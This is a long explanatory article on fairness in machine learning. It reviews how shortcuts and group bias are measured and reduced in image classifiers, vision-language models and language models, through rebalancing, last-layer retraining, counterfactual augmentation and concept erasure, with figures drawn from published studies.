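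Last-layer retraining applies this idea to a real network. The developer trains the network in the standard way on all the data, freezes all the earlier layers, and trains a new last layer on a small set of images with groups of equal size. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Training the new layer can take only minutes on one graphics processor.

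Kirichenko and colleagues also showed standard models the same kinds of birds on a plain grey background. A model that had scored 73.8% on the worst group with ordinary backgrounds scored 93.7% with grey ones. They trained another model with no minority images, so that the background predicted the bird perfectly. It scored 38.4% with ordinary backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. Both models had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5%.

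These networks had a head start because they had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that includes many birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in networks trained from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and the object to classify in the bottom half. They could usually identify the object from the network's features even when the network's answers followed the digit. The exception was when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the object, such as a car or truck in a photograph, was much harder to learn.

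Hill and colleagues asked why retraining the last layer helps so much, since it had seemed to work even on data as unbalanced as the original training set. Their experiments did not support their first explanation, a subtle effect of how networks compress their training examples. The gain came mainly from better balance between the groups in the data used for retraining. When that data was as unbalanced as the original training set, retraining brought no improvement over standard training. Last-layer retraining is therefore still a form of rebalancing, but it needs far fewer balanced images.

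### Which method works best?

Researchers disagree about how the methods rank, partly because the results depend heavily on how carefully each team tunes its models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that acts on the features during training. It computes how the average features of the same kind of bird differ between land and water backgrounds, then penalizes the last layer for relying on that difference and rewards it for using the difference between the two kinds of bird on the same background. The method reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, well above the paper's figure for group DRO, but other teams obtained a far higher figure for group DRO than the paper did.

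| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 85.5% | 74.9% | 69.1% |
| Subsampling | – | 89.1% | – | – |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 87.6% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% | – | 78.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | – | – | 92.9% | – |

The figures for standard training differ by more than 20 percentage points, more than the gap between most of the remedies. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and chose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate set of images. That selection alone brought standard training to 85.5%. Waterbirds also contains some incorrect labels, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence that one method is better. These results suggest that rebalancing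 helps, and that elaborate methods have only a small and uncertain advantage over simple ones on this dataset.

### How much of the shortcut remains?

A model with higher worst-group accuracy may still use the shortcut. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the influence of each feature directly, using pictures that place a digit next to an object. They replaced the object with one from another picture and recorded how much the model's output changed, then did the same with the digit. If swapping the object changes the output by 0.7 and swapping the digit changes it by 0.3, the object accounts for 70% of the total influence.

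In a network with standard training, the object's share was 69.9%. Retraining the last layer raised it to 81.6%, while a network trained on pictures without the shortcut reached 95.6%. So retraining removed less than half of the digit's excess influence. Chew and Wang trace the remainder to a step that averages each feature over the whole picture. Before that step, the network responds to the digit and the object at different places in the image. Averaging mixes the two responses into a single number, so the last layer cannot keep one without the other. When they replaced the average with a component that learns which parts of the picture to include, the object's share rose to 95.2%.

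Medical images show the same problem. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used photographs of skin lesions from a public archive. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the cancers did. The researchers added patches to some of the cancer images to test all four combinations: harmless lesions and cancers, each with and without a patch.

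| Accuracy | Standard training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The retrained model found many more of the cancers, but it also mistook more harmless lesions without a patch for cancer. Those lesions became the new worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, not to the 85.8% that Le and colleagues highlight. They also mapped which parts of a photograph activated individual units in the network. Some units that the retrained model still used responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when one was present. Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps can be inaccurate, but the results agree with Chew and Wang's measurements.

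Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that a new classifier using features from every layer did significantly better. A new last layer therefore does not always recover all the relevant information, though Kirichenko and colleagues were right that it is often there.

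### Photographs of people

The same methods improve results on photographs of people when the shortcut is known. CelebA's training set has 22,880 photographs of blond women and 1,387 of blond men, so a model can use gender as a clue to hair colour. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 47.8% with standard training, 83.3% with equal sampling and 88.9% with group DRO. Mistakes about hair colour are unlikely to harm anyone, but commercial systems make more serious ones.

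For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They used the photographs to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

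Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that public criticism had pushed the named companies to act. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training data, among other changes, so rebalancing probably explains some of its improvement. But the second audit used the same photographs as the first and did not test how the new versions would perform on other faces or tasks.

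Balancing the labels can also leave a bias in place. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Tianlu Wang and colleagues studied models that recognise objects and activities in photographs of people. They trained a second model to guess a person's gender from the correct labels for a photograph, such as "oven" and "knife", and then from the labels that the image model predicted. If the second model guesses more accurately from the predicted labels, the image model has amplified the link between labels and gender. Wang and colleagues found that it had, and the amplification was about as strong after they balanced the data so that each label appeared equally often with men and women.

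The likely reason is that a photograph contains much more than its labels record. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children appear more often in the pictures of women, and nobody has labeled the children. A model that associates children with cooking will predict "cooking" more often for women. Balancing removes the correlations that a developer has thought to count. In Waterbirds, that includes the only one that matters, but real photographs can contain many others.

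Google took a different approach after Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, discovered in 2015 that Google Photos had labeled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. The company apologised and blocked the label. When *Wired* tested the service for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, even in a collection that contained pictures of those animals. The app still could not find gorillas when *The New York Times* published *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Blocking the label is a case of masking. It prevented a repeat of the insult, which was worth doing quickly, but it does not teach a model to tell people from apes, and it stops people from finding their own pictures of gorillas.

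### Models that learn from captions

Vision-language models raise the problem on a larger scale. The best known is CLIP, from OpenAI, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures. It turns each picture and phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of matching pairs similar. To classify a bird, a user can compare its picture with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and choose the phrase with the closer embedding. This requires no further training, which is when a user would normally correct a shortcut.

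Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, found that one version of CLIP classified only 45.3% of the worst group in Waterbirds correctly, compared with 84.4% on average. The background alone tended to push CLIP toward the same answer as the whole picture. Their method uses other models to outline the bird, then alters the rest of the picture until it is equally similar to the phrases for both classes. This raised worst-group accuracy to 71.6%. Because the method changes the picture and not CLIP itself, CLIP still relies on the background when used without this step. In two smaller versions of CLIP, average accuracy fell by 5 and 8 percentage points.

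In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers could prevent the problem by balancing the captions and pictures before training. Their algorithm balances both how often each group appears, such as the number of pictures of women and men, and how often a group appears together with something else, such as an occupation. Continuing to train an existing model on balanced data worked well against the first kind of imbalance but less well against the second, which is behind most stereotypes. Balancing tended to make the models better at classifying pictures but sometimes made them worse at matching pictures with captions. With a newer model and better-filtered data, both abilities improved slightly. Accuracy on ImageNet, for example, rose from 77% to 77.5%.

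Larger models do not reliably solve the problem either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, or trainable weights. It used ImageNet to measure general ability, CelebA to test for reliance on one shortcut, and UrbanCars for two at once. In UrbanCars, the model must classify a car as an urban or a country type. The car appears in a matching or mismatching scene, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow.

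The researchers compared the models' ranking by size with their ranking by performance, using a correlation where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 for accuracy on ImageNet, and for worst-group accuracy it was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. Even the CelebA result may be due more to data than to size. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones on average scored 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on the worst group in CelebA and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with about as many gains as losses, so they do not show that increasing size worsens performance.

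Training data made a more consistent difference. The amount of data correlated with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars at 0.41. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Those models also differed in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. General accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group in UrbanCars.

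### Removing group information with a formula

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires no training. It is closely related to concept erasure, which is meant to make a chosen attribute unreadable in a model's representations. The method uses a language model to turn a phrase such as "a photo of a doctor" into versions such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The difference between the embeddings of these versions gives a direction that represents gender. The method then splits the original embedding into a part along that direction and a perpendicular part, which should hold everything else.

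Deleting the gender part entirely would make the phrase equally similar to both versions, but would also move the embedding further from its original meaning. Lian and colleagues look for a compromise. Let a be the length of the gender part in the original embedding, b the length of the rest, and α the length of the gender part that remains afterwards. Embeddings have length 1, so a² + b² = 1. The loss of meaning is one minus the similarity between the old embedding and the new one:

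V(α) = 1 − αa − b√(1 − α²)

As α falls, less gender information remains but V rises. Lian and colleagues do not know how a future user will weigh the two, so they choose the α that minimizes the larger of α and V(α), which occurs where the two are equal. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, α is about 0.13. The method then removes nearly four fifths of the gender part with a loss of 0.13, while removing all of it would give a loss of 0.20.

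The method needs no labeled pictures, works on both pictures and text, and can handle combinations such as gender and skin tone. Lian and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods on several measures of fairness while preserving the models' performance. But it leaves some group information in place by design, and its guarantee limits the change in the embeddings, not the number of mistakes in a particular task. Someone still has to name the groups in advance. Removing gender can also be wrong, such as when a user asks for a picture of a male nurse, and image generators that force diversity can go wrong in a similar way.

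### Fair at one hospital, unfair at another

All of these methods need some evidence about how groups and answers are related, and that relationship can change from place to place. Yang and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences for medicine in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye images, and tested the X-ray models on data from several sources. The models used demographic information, such as signs of a patient's age or race, as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

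Rebalancing and related methods reduced the gaps between groups on new patients from the same source as the training data, often with little loss of accuracy. But the models that were fairest on these patients were often not the fairest on data from other sources. A correction that suits one hospital's mix of patients, diseases and scanners may be too weak or too strong for another's. The models that did best in new places often had features that contained the least demographic information. A hospital that buys a model therefore cannot rely on the developer's fairness tests and needs to check the error rates among its own patients.

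### Finding the group labels

Checking error rates by group, or rebalancing the groups, requires knowing which group each image belongs to. Group DRO needs this information for every training image. Last-layer retraining needs it only for a small balanced set, which is one of its main advantages. Even methods that train without group labels usually need some labels to choose between versions of a model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged across four datasets, fell by 10 to 24 percentage points depending on the method.

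Imperfect labels can still help. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with one for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which split the data into 64 groups. Group DRO scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training.

Other methods try to infer the groups. One popular approach trains a first model briefly, treats its mistakes as the images where the shortcut fails, and gives those images more weight when training a second model. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues found that this scored 85.6%, about the same as well-tuned standard training. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-generating model to break each picture into separate concepts,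 then treats those that most strongly drive a biased classifier as suspected shortcuts. This assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the right features. If the bird were easier to recognise than the background, such a method could mistake the bird for the shortcut.

For people, the labels are often missing for legal and ethical reasons. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception for correcting bias. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, must not share them with anyone else, and must delete them once they have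 corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Developers relying on the exception still have to obtain the data, so a hospital that has never recorded its patients' ethnicity would have to ask them for it.

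## What does training on swapped examples teach a language model?

Text is easier to edit than images, so developers can create new examples instead of only giving more weight to existing ones, as they do when rebalancing images. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples that differ from the originals only in a group attribute, such as gender. For example, a program can turn a sentence about a male engineer into one about a female engineer by changing "he" to "she". If both versions have the same correct answer, using gender doesn't help a model predict it.

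### How to swap a sentence

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) set out the general procedure. The developer lists pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen". A program copies each training example, replaces the listed words in the copy with their partners, and keeps the original answer. Extra rules keep the grammar correct, so "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her car". The program leaves gendered words alone when they refer to a named person, so "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth". The developer then trains the model on the originals and the copies.

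Suppose a text refers to doctors as "he" 80 times and as "she" 20 times. Swapping adds 80 copies with "she" and 20 with "he", so the combined text has 100 of each. A model that matches these proportions gives "he" a probability of 50% instead of 80%, whether or not 50% is the right figure.

Suppose another 40 sentences describe graduates of a women's college, 30 of them nurses and 10 doctors. The swapped copies say "he" but still name the college, so the combined text describes 60 nurses and 20 doctors who graduated from it. The pronoun no longer helps to predict the job, but the college still does, because 75% of the graduates described are nurses. Hobbies can have the same effect, and no swap list contains them all. The combined text also falsely implies that half of the college's graduates are men.

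### What the first experiments found

The earliest tests used coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that over 80% of the people referred to by gendered pronouns in a standard training set were male. They wrote 3,160 test sentences like "The lawyer hired the assistant because she had too many cases." The context suggests that "she" is the lawyer, but a model that relied on gender stereotypes would choose the assistant.

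Zhao and colleagues retrained a neural system on original and swapped text. They also replaced names with placeholders and used word embeddings from which an earlier method had removed a gender component. The table gives the system's scores out of 100 on sentences of this kind.

| | Answer fits the stereotype | Answer contradicts it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 74.9 | 47.7 | 61.3 |
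| Retrained system | 62.4 | 60.3 | 61.3 |

The gap almost disappeared, but the average did not change. The system had stopped relying on the stereotype without getting any better at using the circumstances. Swapping can teach a model that gender is a poor guide to the answer without teaching it a better way to find the answer.

Lu and colleagues also tested a small language model, comparing the probabilities it gave to occupations after phrases such as "He is a" and "She is a". Simple swapping reduced the difference by 85%, with almost no loss in the model's ability to predict text. This test is lenient because it uses the same swaps as the training. The version with grammar rules and exceptions for named people reduced the difference by only 46%.

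*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) suggests one reason those exceptions can backfire. If a text calls Tom a successful executive and refers to him as "he", the program leaves "he" unchanged in the copy. The link between "he" and "executive" then appears twice in the training data.

Adding more corrections does not always help. When Lu and colleagues combined swapping with removing gender from word embeddings before and after training, one coreference system ended up almost as biased as it was at the start, but in favour of women.

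### Names and indirect associations

Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired 2,500 men's names with 2,500 women's names for swapping, matching them by how common they were and how strongly each belonged to one gender. They also tried making swaps in a random half of the documents instead of adding a swapped copy of every document, which keeps word frequencies closer to those of natural text.

They then looked for indirect bias in word embeddings. For example, "football" and "business" may have similar embeddings because both often appear near male words, and they can stay similar even after neither is closer to "he" than to "she". Swapping that left names unchanged did not solve this problem. Swapping names as well reduced the gender clustering of the words that had been most biased, by 58% on news articles and 39% on Wikipedia.

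Much of the information remained, however. A classifier trained on 1,000 of these words could still identify the original gender association of 88.9% of another 4,000 in the Wikipedia embeddings. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that some indirect associations should stay. For example, "engineer" and "car" are probably related for reasons that have little to do with gender.

*Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes that replacing names with placeholders, as Zhao and colleagues did, doesn't remove the link between names and gender when people use the model, because real documents contain names. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, found that name-based augmentation reduced coreference bias more than anonymising names did.

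### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing a noun's gender often means changing its article and adjectives too, so "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled male engineer) becomes "la ingeniera experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, wrote a program that analyses a sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, and then changes the other words that must agree with it. It produced the correct form for about 90% of the other words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. In phrases such as "an engineer and writer", it sometimes changed one noun but not the other.

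Zmigrod and colleagues trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, with and without the new copies. On average, the copies reduced gender stereotyping by a factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The Spanish model trained without the copies rated "el ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) about 41 times as probable as the feminine version, while the one trained with them rated it about 7 times as probable. Crude swapping led the model to rate the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" nearly 100 times as probable as the correct "la ingeniera buena".

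### Rewriting a whole training corpus

Word lists also work poorly for race and age, since "black" is often just a colour. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite 98,583 passages to change a person's gender, race or age. They trained a model to do the same, used it to rewrite 160 gigabytes of text, and trained a new language model, FairBERTa, on the result. They left words such as "surgeon" unchanged because they wanted to break the link between such words and gender.

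FairBERTa performed as well as its predecessor, RoBERTa, on ordinary language tasks, but the evidence on bias was mixed. The share of word-association tests that showed a significant bias fell from 60% to 36.7%. Another test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one, so a score of 50% means no preference. FairBERTa's score improved from 55.0% to 51.5% for gender but worsened from 53.9% to 57.6% for race. Qian and colleagues suggest that errors in CrowS-Pairs may explain some of the disagreement.

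Rewriting also creates falsehoods. The program turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor, who never reigned in England. Qian and colleagues accept this in research but warn against using the method where facts matter, such as in training a model to detect misinformation. A developer trying to correct a model's biases about groups could also teach it errors about individual people.

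### Two methods from 2026

Simple swapping can also produce text that nobody would write, and training on it can make a model worse at predicting language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, try to prevent this. After swapping the gendered words, they use a larger language model to rephrase each sentence with more context. They then discard the 30% of sentences with the most uncertain meaning, as measured with the smaller model, and fine-tune that model on the rest.

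They tested the resulting models on StereoSet, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an anti-stereotyped one (ideally 50%), and to a meaningful sentence than to a meaningless one (ideally 100%).

| | BERT: stereotyped | BERT: meaningful | GPT-2: stereotyped | GPT-2: meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 77.5% |
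| Simple swapping | 58.6% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| Context-aware swapping | 57.8% | 78.7% | 56.1% | 75.3% |

The extra context mainly repaired the damage to language ability. It reduced the preference for stereotypes by only about one percentage point more than simple swapping. The larger model may also have stereotypes of its own, which could enter the added context.

HEIMAT, a method that Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, needs no existing text to swap. It uses templates to find contexts in which a model is biased. One prompt describes a person who has driven long-haul trucks for twenty years and asks the model to fill in the person's gender. HEIMAT takes the model's five most probable words, asks it for related and opposite words, and builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. It then fine-tunes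 the model to make the same predictions for every prompt in a set, by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

L = (1/n) × Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here n is the number of prompts, pᵢ is the model's set of probabilities for prompt i, p̄ is the average of these sets, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model predicts "doctor" for a man with 90% probability and "nurse" with 10%, and the reverse for a woman. The average is 50% for each job, and the loss is about 0.37. The loss falls to zero whenever the two predictions match, whether or not they are accurate. This happens if both become 50% for each job, but also if the model predicts "nurse" with 90% probability for everyone.

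On CrowS-Pairs, HEIMAT moved BERT's score for gender from 58.0% to exactly 50%, the ideal, and its score for race from 58.1% to 47.5%. Performance on ordinary language tasks barely changed. Lan and colleagues also report improvements in categories they had not targeted, but their results there are mixed. BERT's score for religion moved closer to 50%, from 71.4% to 43.8%, while its score for age moved away, from 55.2% to 63.2%. This is an example of bias spillover, a change in bias towards one group caused by an intervention aimed at another. In a French model, even the score for race, a targeted category, ended further from 50% than it began, going from 53.0% to 41.7%.

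A score near 50% can also miss problems in the text a model writes. In an example from Lan and colleagues, Llama-2 continued a sentence about a Black man's Sunday with a police killing. After HEIMAT, the continuation put him in a coma following an accident. They count this as progress because the new version no longer blames an attacker, but it still describes a disaster. One example cannot show how common such continuations are.

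### When does ignoring a swap mean ignoring gender?

The argument for augmentation depends on the causal claim that a model does not use a person's gender if changing it never changes the model's decision. Computer scientists call this property counterfactual invariance. A swap tests it only if the new text is what someone would have written had the person's gender been different and everything else about them the same. Changing "she" to "he" may alter too little if the text says the person attended a women's college, because a man would not have gone there. In a medical record, the same change may produce an impossible case, such as a man with a uterus.

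Training on swapped examples produces a counterfactually invariant model if the rewriting is perfect and the data unlimited. But few organisations can retrain a leading language model. A user might instead rewrite each text before the model evaluates it, so that the gender in the text is unrelated to the person's real gender. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2025) shows that this simple approach can fail to treat individuals equally.

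Suppose a country drafts men by a lottery that picks half of all birthdays, and women never serve. The biographies of drafted men mention their service, and a model accepts only applicants who served. A program then rewrites every biography as a man's. A woman's biography does not reveal whether she would have served if she were a man, so the program adds military service at random half of the time. The model now accepts half of the men and half of the women, but it still treats individuals unequally, because it always accepts a man with a drafted birthday, while a woman with the same birthday has only a 50% chance.

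The program can solve this problem by using dates of birth. It adds military service only for women whose birthdays came up, and each person then gets the same decision whether the original biography described a man or a woman. Cotta and Maddison generalise this idea as stratified invariance:

P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | S = s)

Ŷ(z) is the decision the model would make if the attribute had the value z, and S is the extra information, here the date of birth. The equation must hold for every decision y, every value s and every pair of attribute values z and z′. This means that among people with the same S, changing the attribute would not change how often the model makes each decision. If S contains no information, only the overall rate of each decision has to stay the same when the attribute changes. If S contains everything else that affects the decision, each person's decision has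 to stay the same.

Cotta and Maddison prove that rewriting guided by S achieves this if the program can identify the original attribute and generate realistic alternatives. A tester can check the result by comparing decisions across groups for people with the same S, provided S accounts for any other reason the decisions might differ. This check amounts to demographic parity if there is no S, and to equalized odds if S is the correct answer.

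In practice, a language model removes every sign of the attribute from a text and then adds a randomly chosen value. A model then answers based on the new version. Most tests repeated this process three times and used the majority answer. When the original value of the attribute was unknown, the model guessed it. The method reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model, compared with 14 for the best simple prompt for an unbiased answer. When Llama 3 classified biographies as those of nurses or surgeons, the largest gap between men and women with the same occupation fell from 16.6 to 6.4 percentage points.

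Each estimate of bias came from only 200 examples. In artificial tests where the researchers knew all the relevant facts, giving the model more of those facts generally made its decisions about individuals more consistent, but never perfectly consistent. The researchers' strongest assumption is that a language model can write a realistic counterfactual, although its training data rarely include two versions of the same person's life. The method leaves the model itself unchanged, so its bias returns when someone skips the rewriting step.

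### Do models generalise beyond the edits they have seen?

The coreference experiments are somewhat encouraging because the test sentences were quite unlike the training text. But the experiments tested the same pronouns the program had swapped. Evidence from other kinds of editing is less encouraging.

In one approach, people edit a sentence slightly so that its correct answer changes, hoping the model will learn which words matter. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested this on a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The edited examples improved performance on new kinds of text, but no more than a similar number of ordinary examples did. The edited examples sometimes made models less robust to difficult test cases.

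*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) proposes as an explanation that a model may learn only the features that the editors happened to change. If they always reversed a sentence's meaning by adding "not", the model might learn to look for "not" and overlook "hardly". Gender swaps, unlike these edits, leave the correct answer unchanged, but a model trained on swapped pronouns could just as easily learn to ignore only pronouns.

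Speech recognition offers a closer parallel. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, reports that adding particular accents to the training data improved recognition only for those accents. A model first trained on native speakers even made more errors on some accents.

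## Can group information be erased from a model's representations?

Concept erasure transforms a trained model's activations so that they no longer reveal a chosen attribute, such as gender. Unlike counterfactual augmentation, it does not require retraining the model. If the activations that reach a hiring classifier contain no information about gender, the classifier cannot use gender, regardless of which words in the CV indicated it. Researchers first tried this on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, or vector.

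### A gender direction in word vectors

Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a popular embedding trained on Google News articles. In this embedding, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the one for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

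They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", calculated the difference within each pair, and found the single direction that best accounts for all ten differences. Call this gender direction g, and give it and every word vector w a length of 1. The product w·g (multiply the matching numbers and add the results) then measures how far a word leans towards "she" or "he". To neutralize a word, the method subtracts the part of its vector that lies along g and stretches the rest back to length 1:

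w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Suppose vectors have only three numbers and g is (1, 0, 0), so that the first number measures gender.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| captain | (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

None of the three words now leans towards either gender. The method does not change words like "queen" because they are gendered by definition. It also adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. This has a small drawback, since "to grandfather a regulation" has a meaning that "to grandmother" lacks.

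Crowdworkers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the correction and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word meaning barely changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues also noticed an indirect bias. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. After the correction, "receptionist" ranked lower among the occupations closest to "softball", but they had no correct answer to compare the result with and did not measure indirect bias across the whole vocabulary.

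### Stereotyped words still cluster together

In the small example, the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" was 0.97 before the correction and is still 0.96 after it, while the similarity between "nurse" and "captain" is 0. Anyone who knows that "receptionist" is a stereotypically female word can guess that "nurse" is too. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the same thing happens in two real embeddings, the corrected Google News embedding and GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe's training pushes gender into the last number of each vector so that users can drop it.

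They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original embedding, excluding those listed as gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without giving it any gender information. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words to predict each word's original gender association, and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

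| | Google News, original | Google News, corrected | GloVe, standard | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender association | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers original gender association | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Men's and women's names also kept significantly different associations with career, mathematics and science words. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it, so removing the direction mostly hides the bias. A classifier that learns from past hiring decisions to favour some stereotypically male words could still extend that preference to other such words.

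Some of the recovered gender information may be legitimate, since the most female words in one embedding included "bra" and "breastfeeding". The tests also used words rather than hiring decisions, so they show that a classifier could pick up the bias but not whether it would.

### Removing one direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents iterative nullspace projection, a method that uses the data to find which directions to remove. It first trains a linear classifier to predict gender from a word's vector. The classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds the results, so its weights define a direction. The method subtracts the part of every vector that lies along this direction, so the classifier gives every word the same score. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, removes that direction too, and repeats until no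 linear classifier predicts gender better than guessing.

Ten rounds on a word embedding reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%. Removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" left it at 80.7%, so gender is evidently encoded in many directions that people would not think to list. The rounds also removed the male and female clusters. The type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used then did no better than chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so whether gender information appears to be gone depends on the classifier used to test for it.

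Ravfogel and colleagues also applied the method to about 393,000 biographies from the web. They used the language model BERT to turn each biography into a vector, and a linear classifier to predict the person's profession from it. They measured unfairness by the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified the profession of women and men in the same job. If it identifies 80% of male surgeons and 60% of female surgeons, the gap is 0.20. Across 28 professions, the typical gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

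Accuracy can fall much further when the erased attribute helps to predict the answer. In another experiment, a model judged whether tweets were happy or sad, and the researchers removed information about whether the writer used African American English. When this dialect was equally common in happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell by one percentage point. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones used it, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

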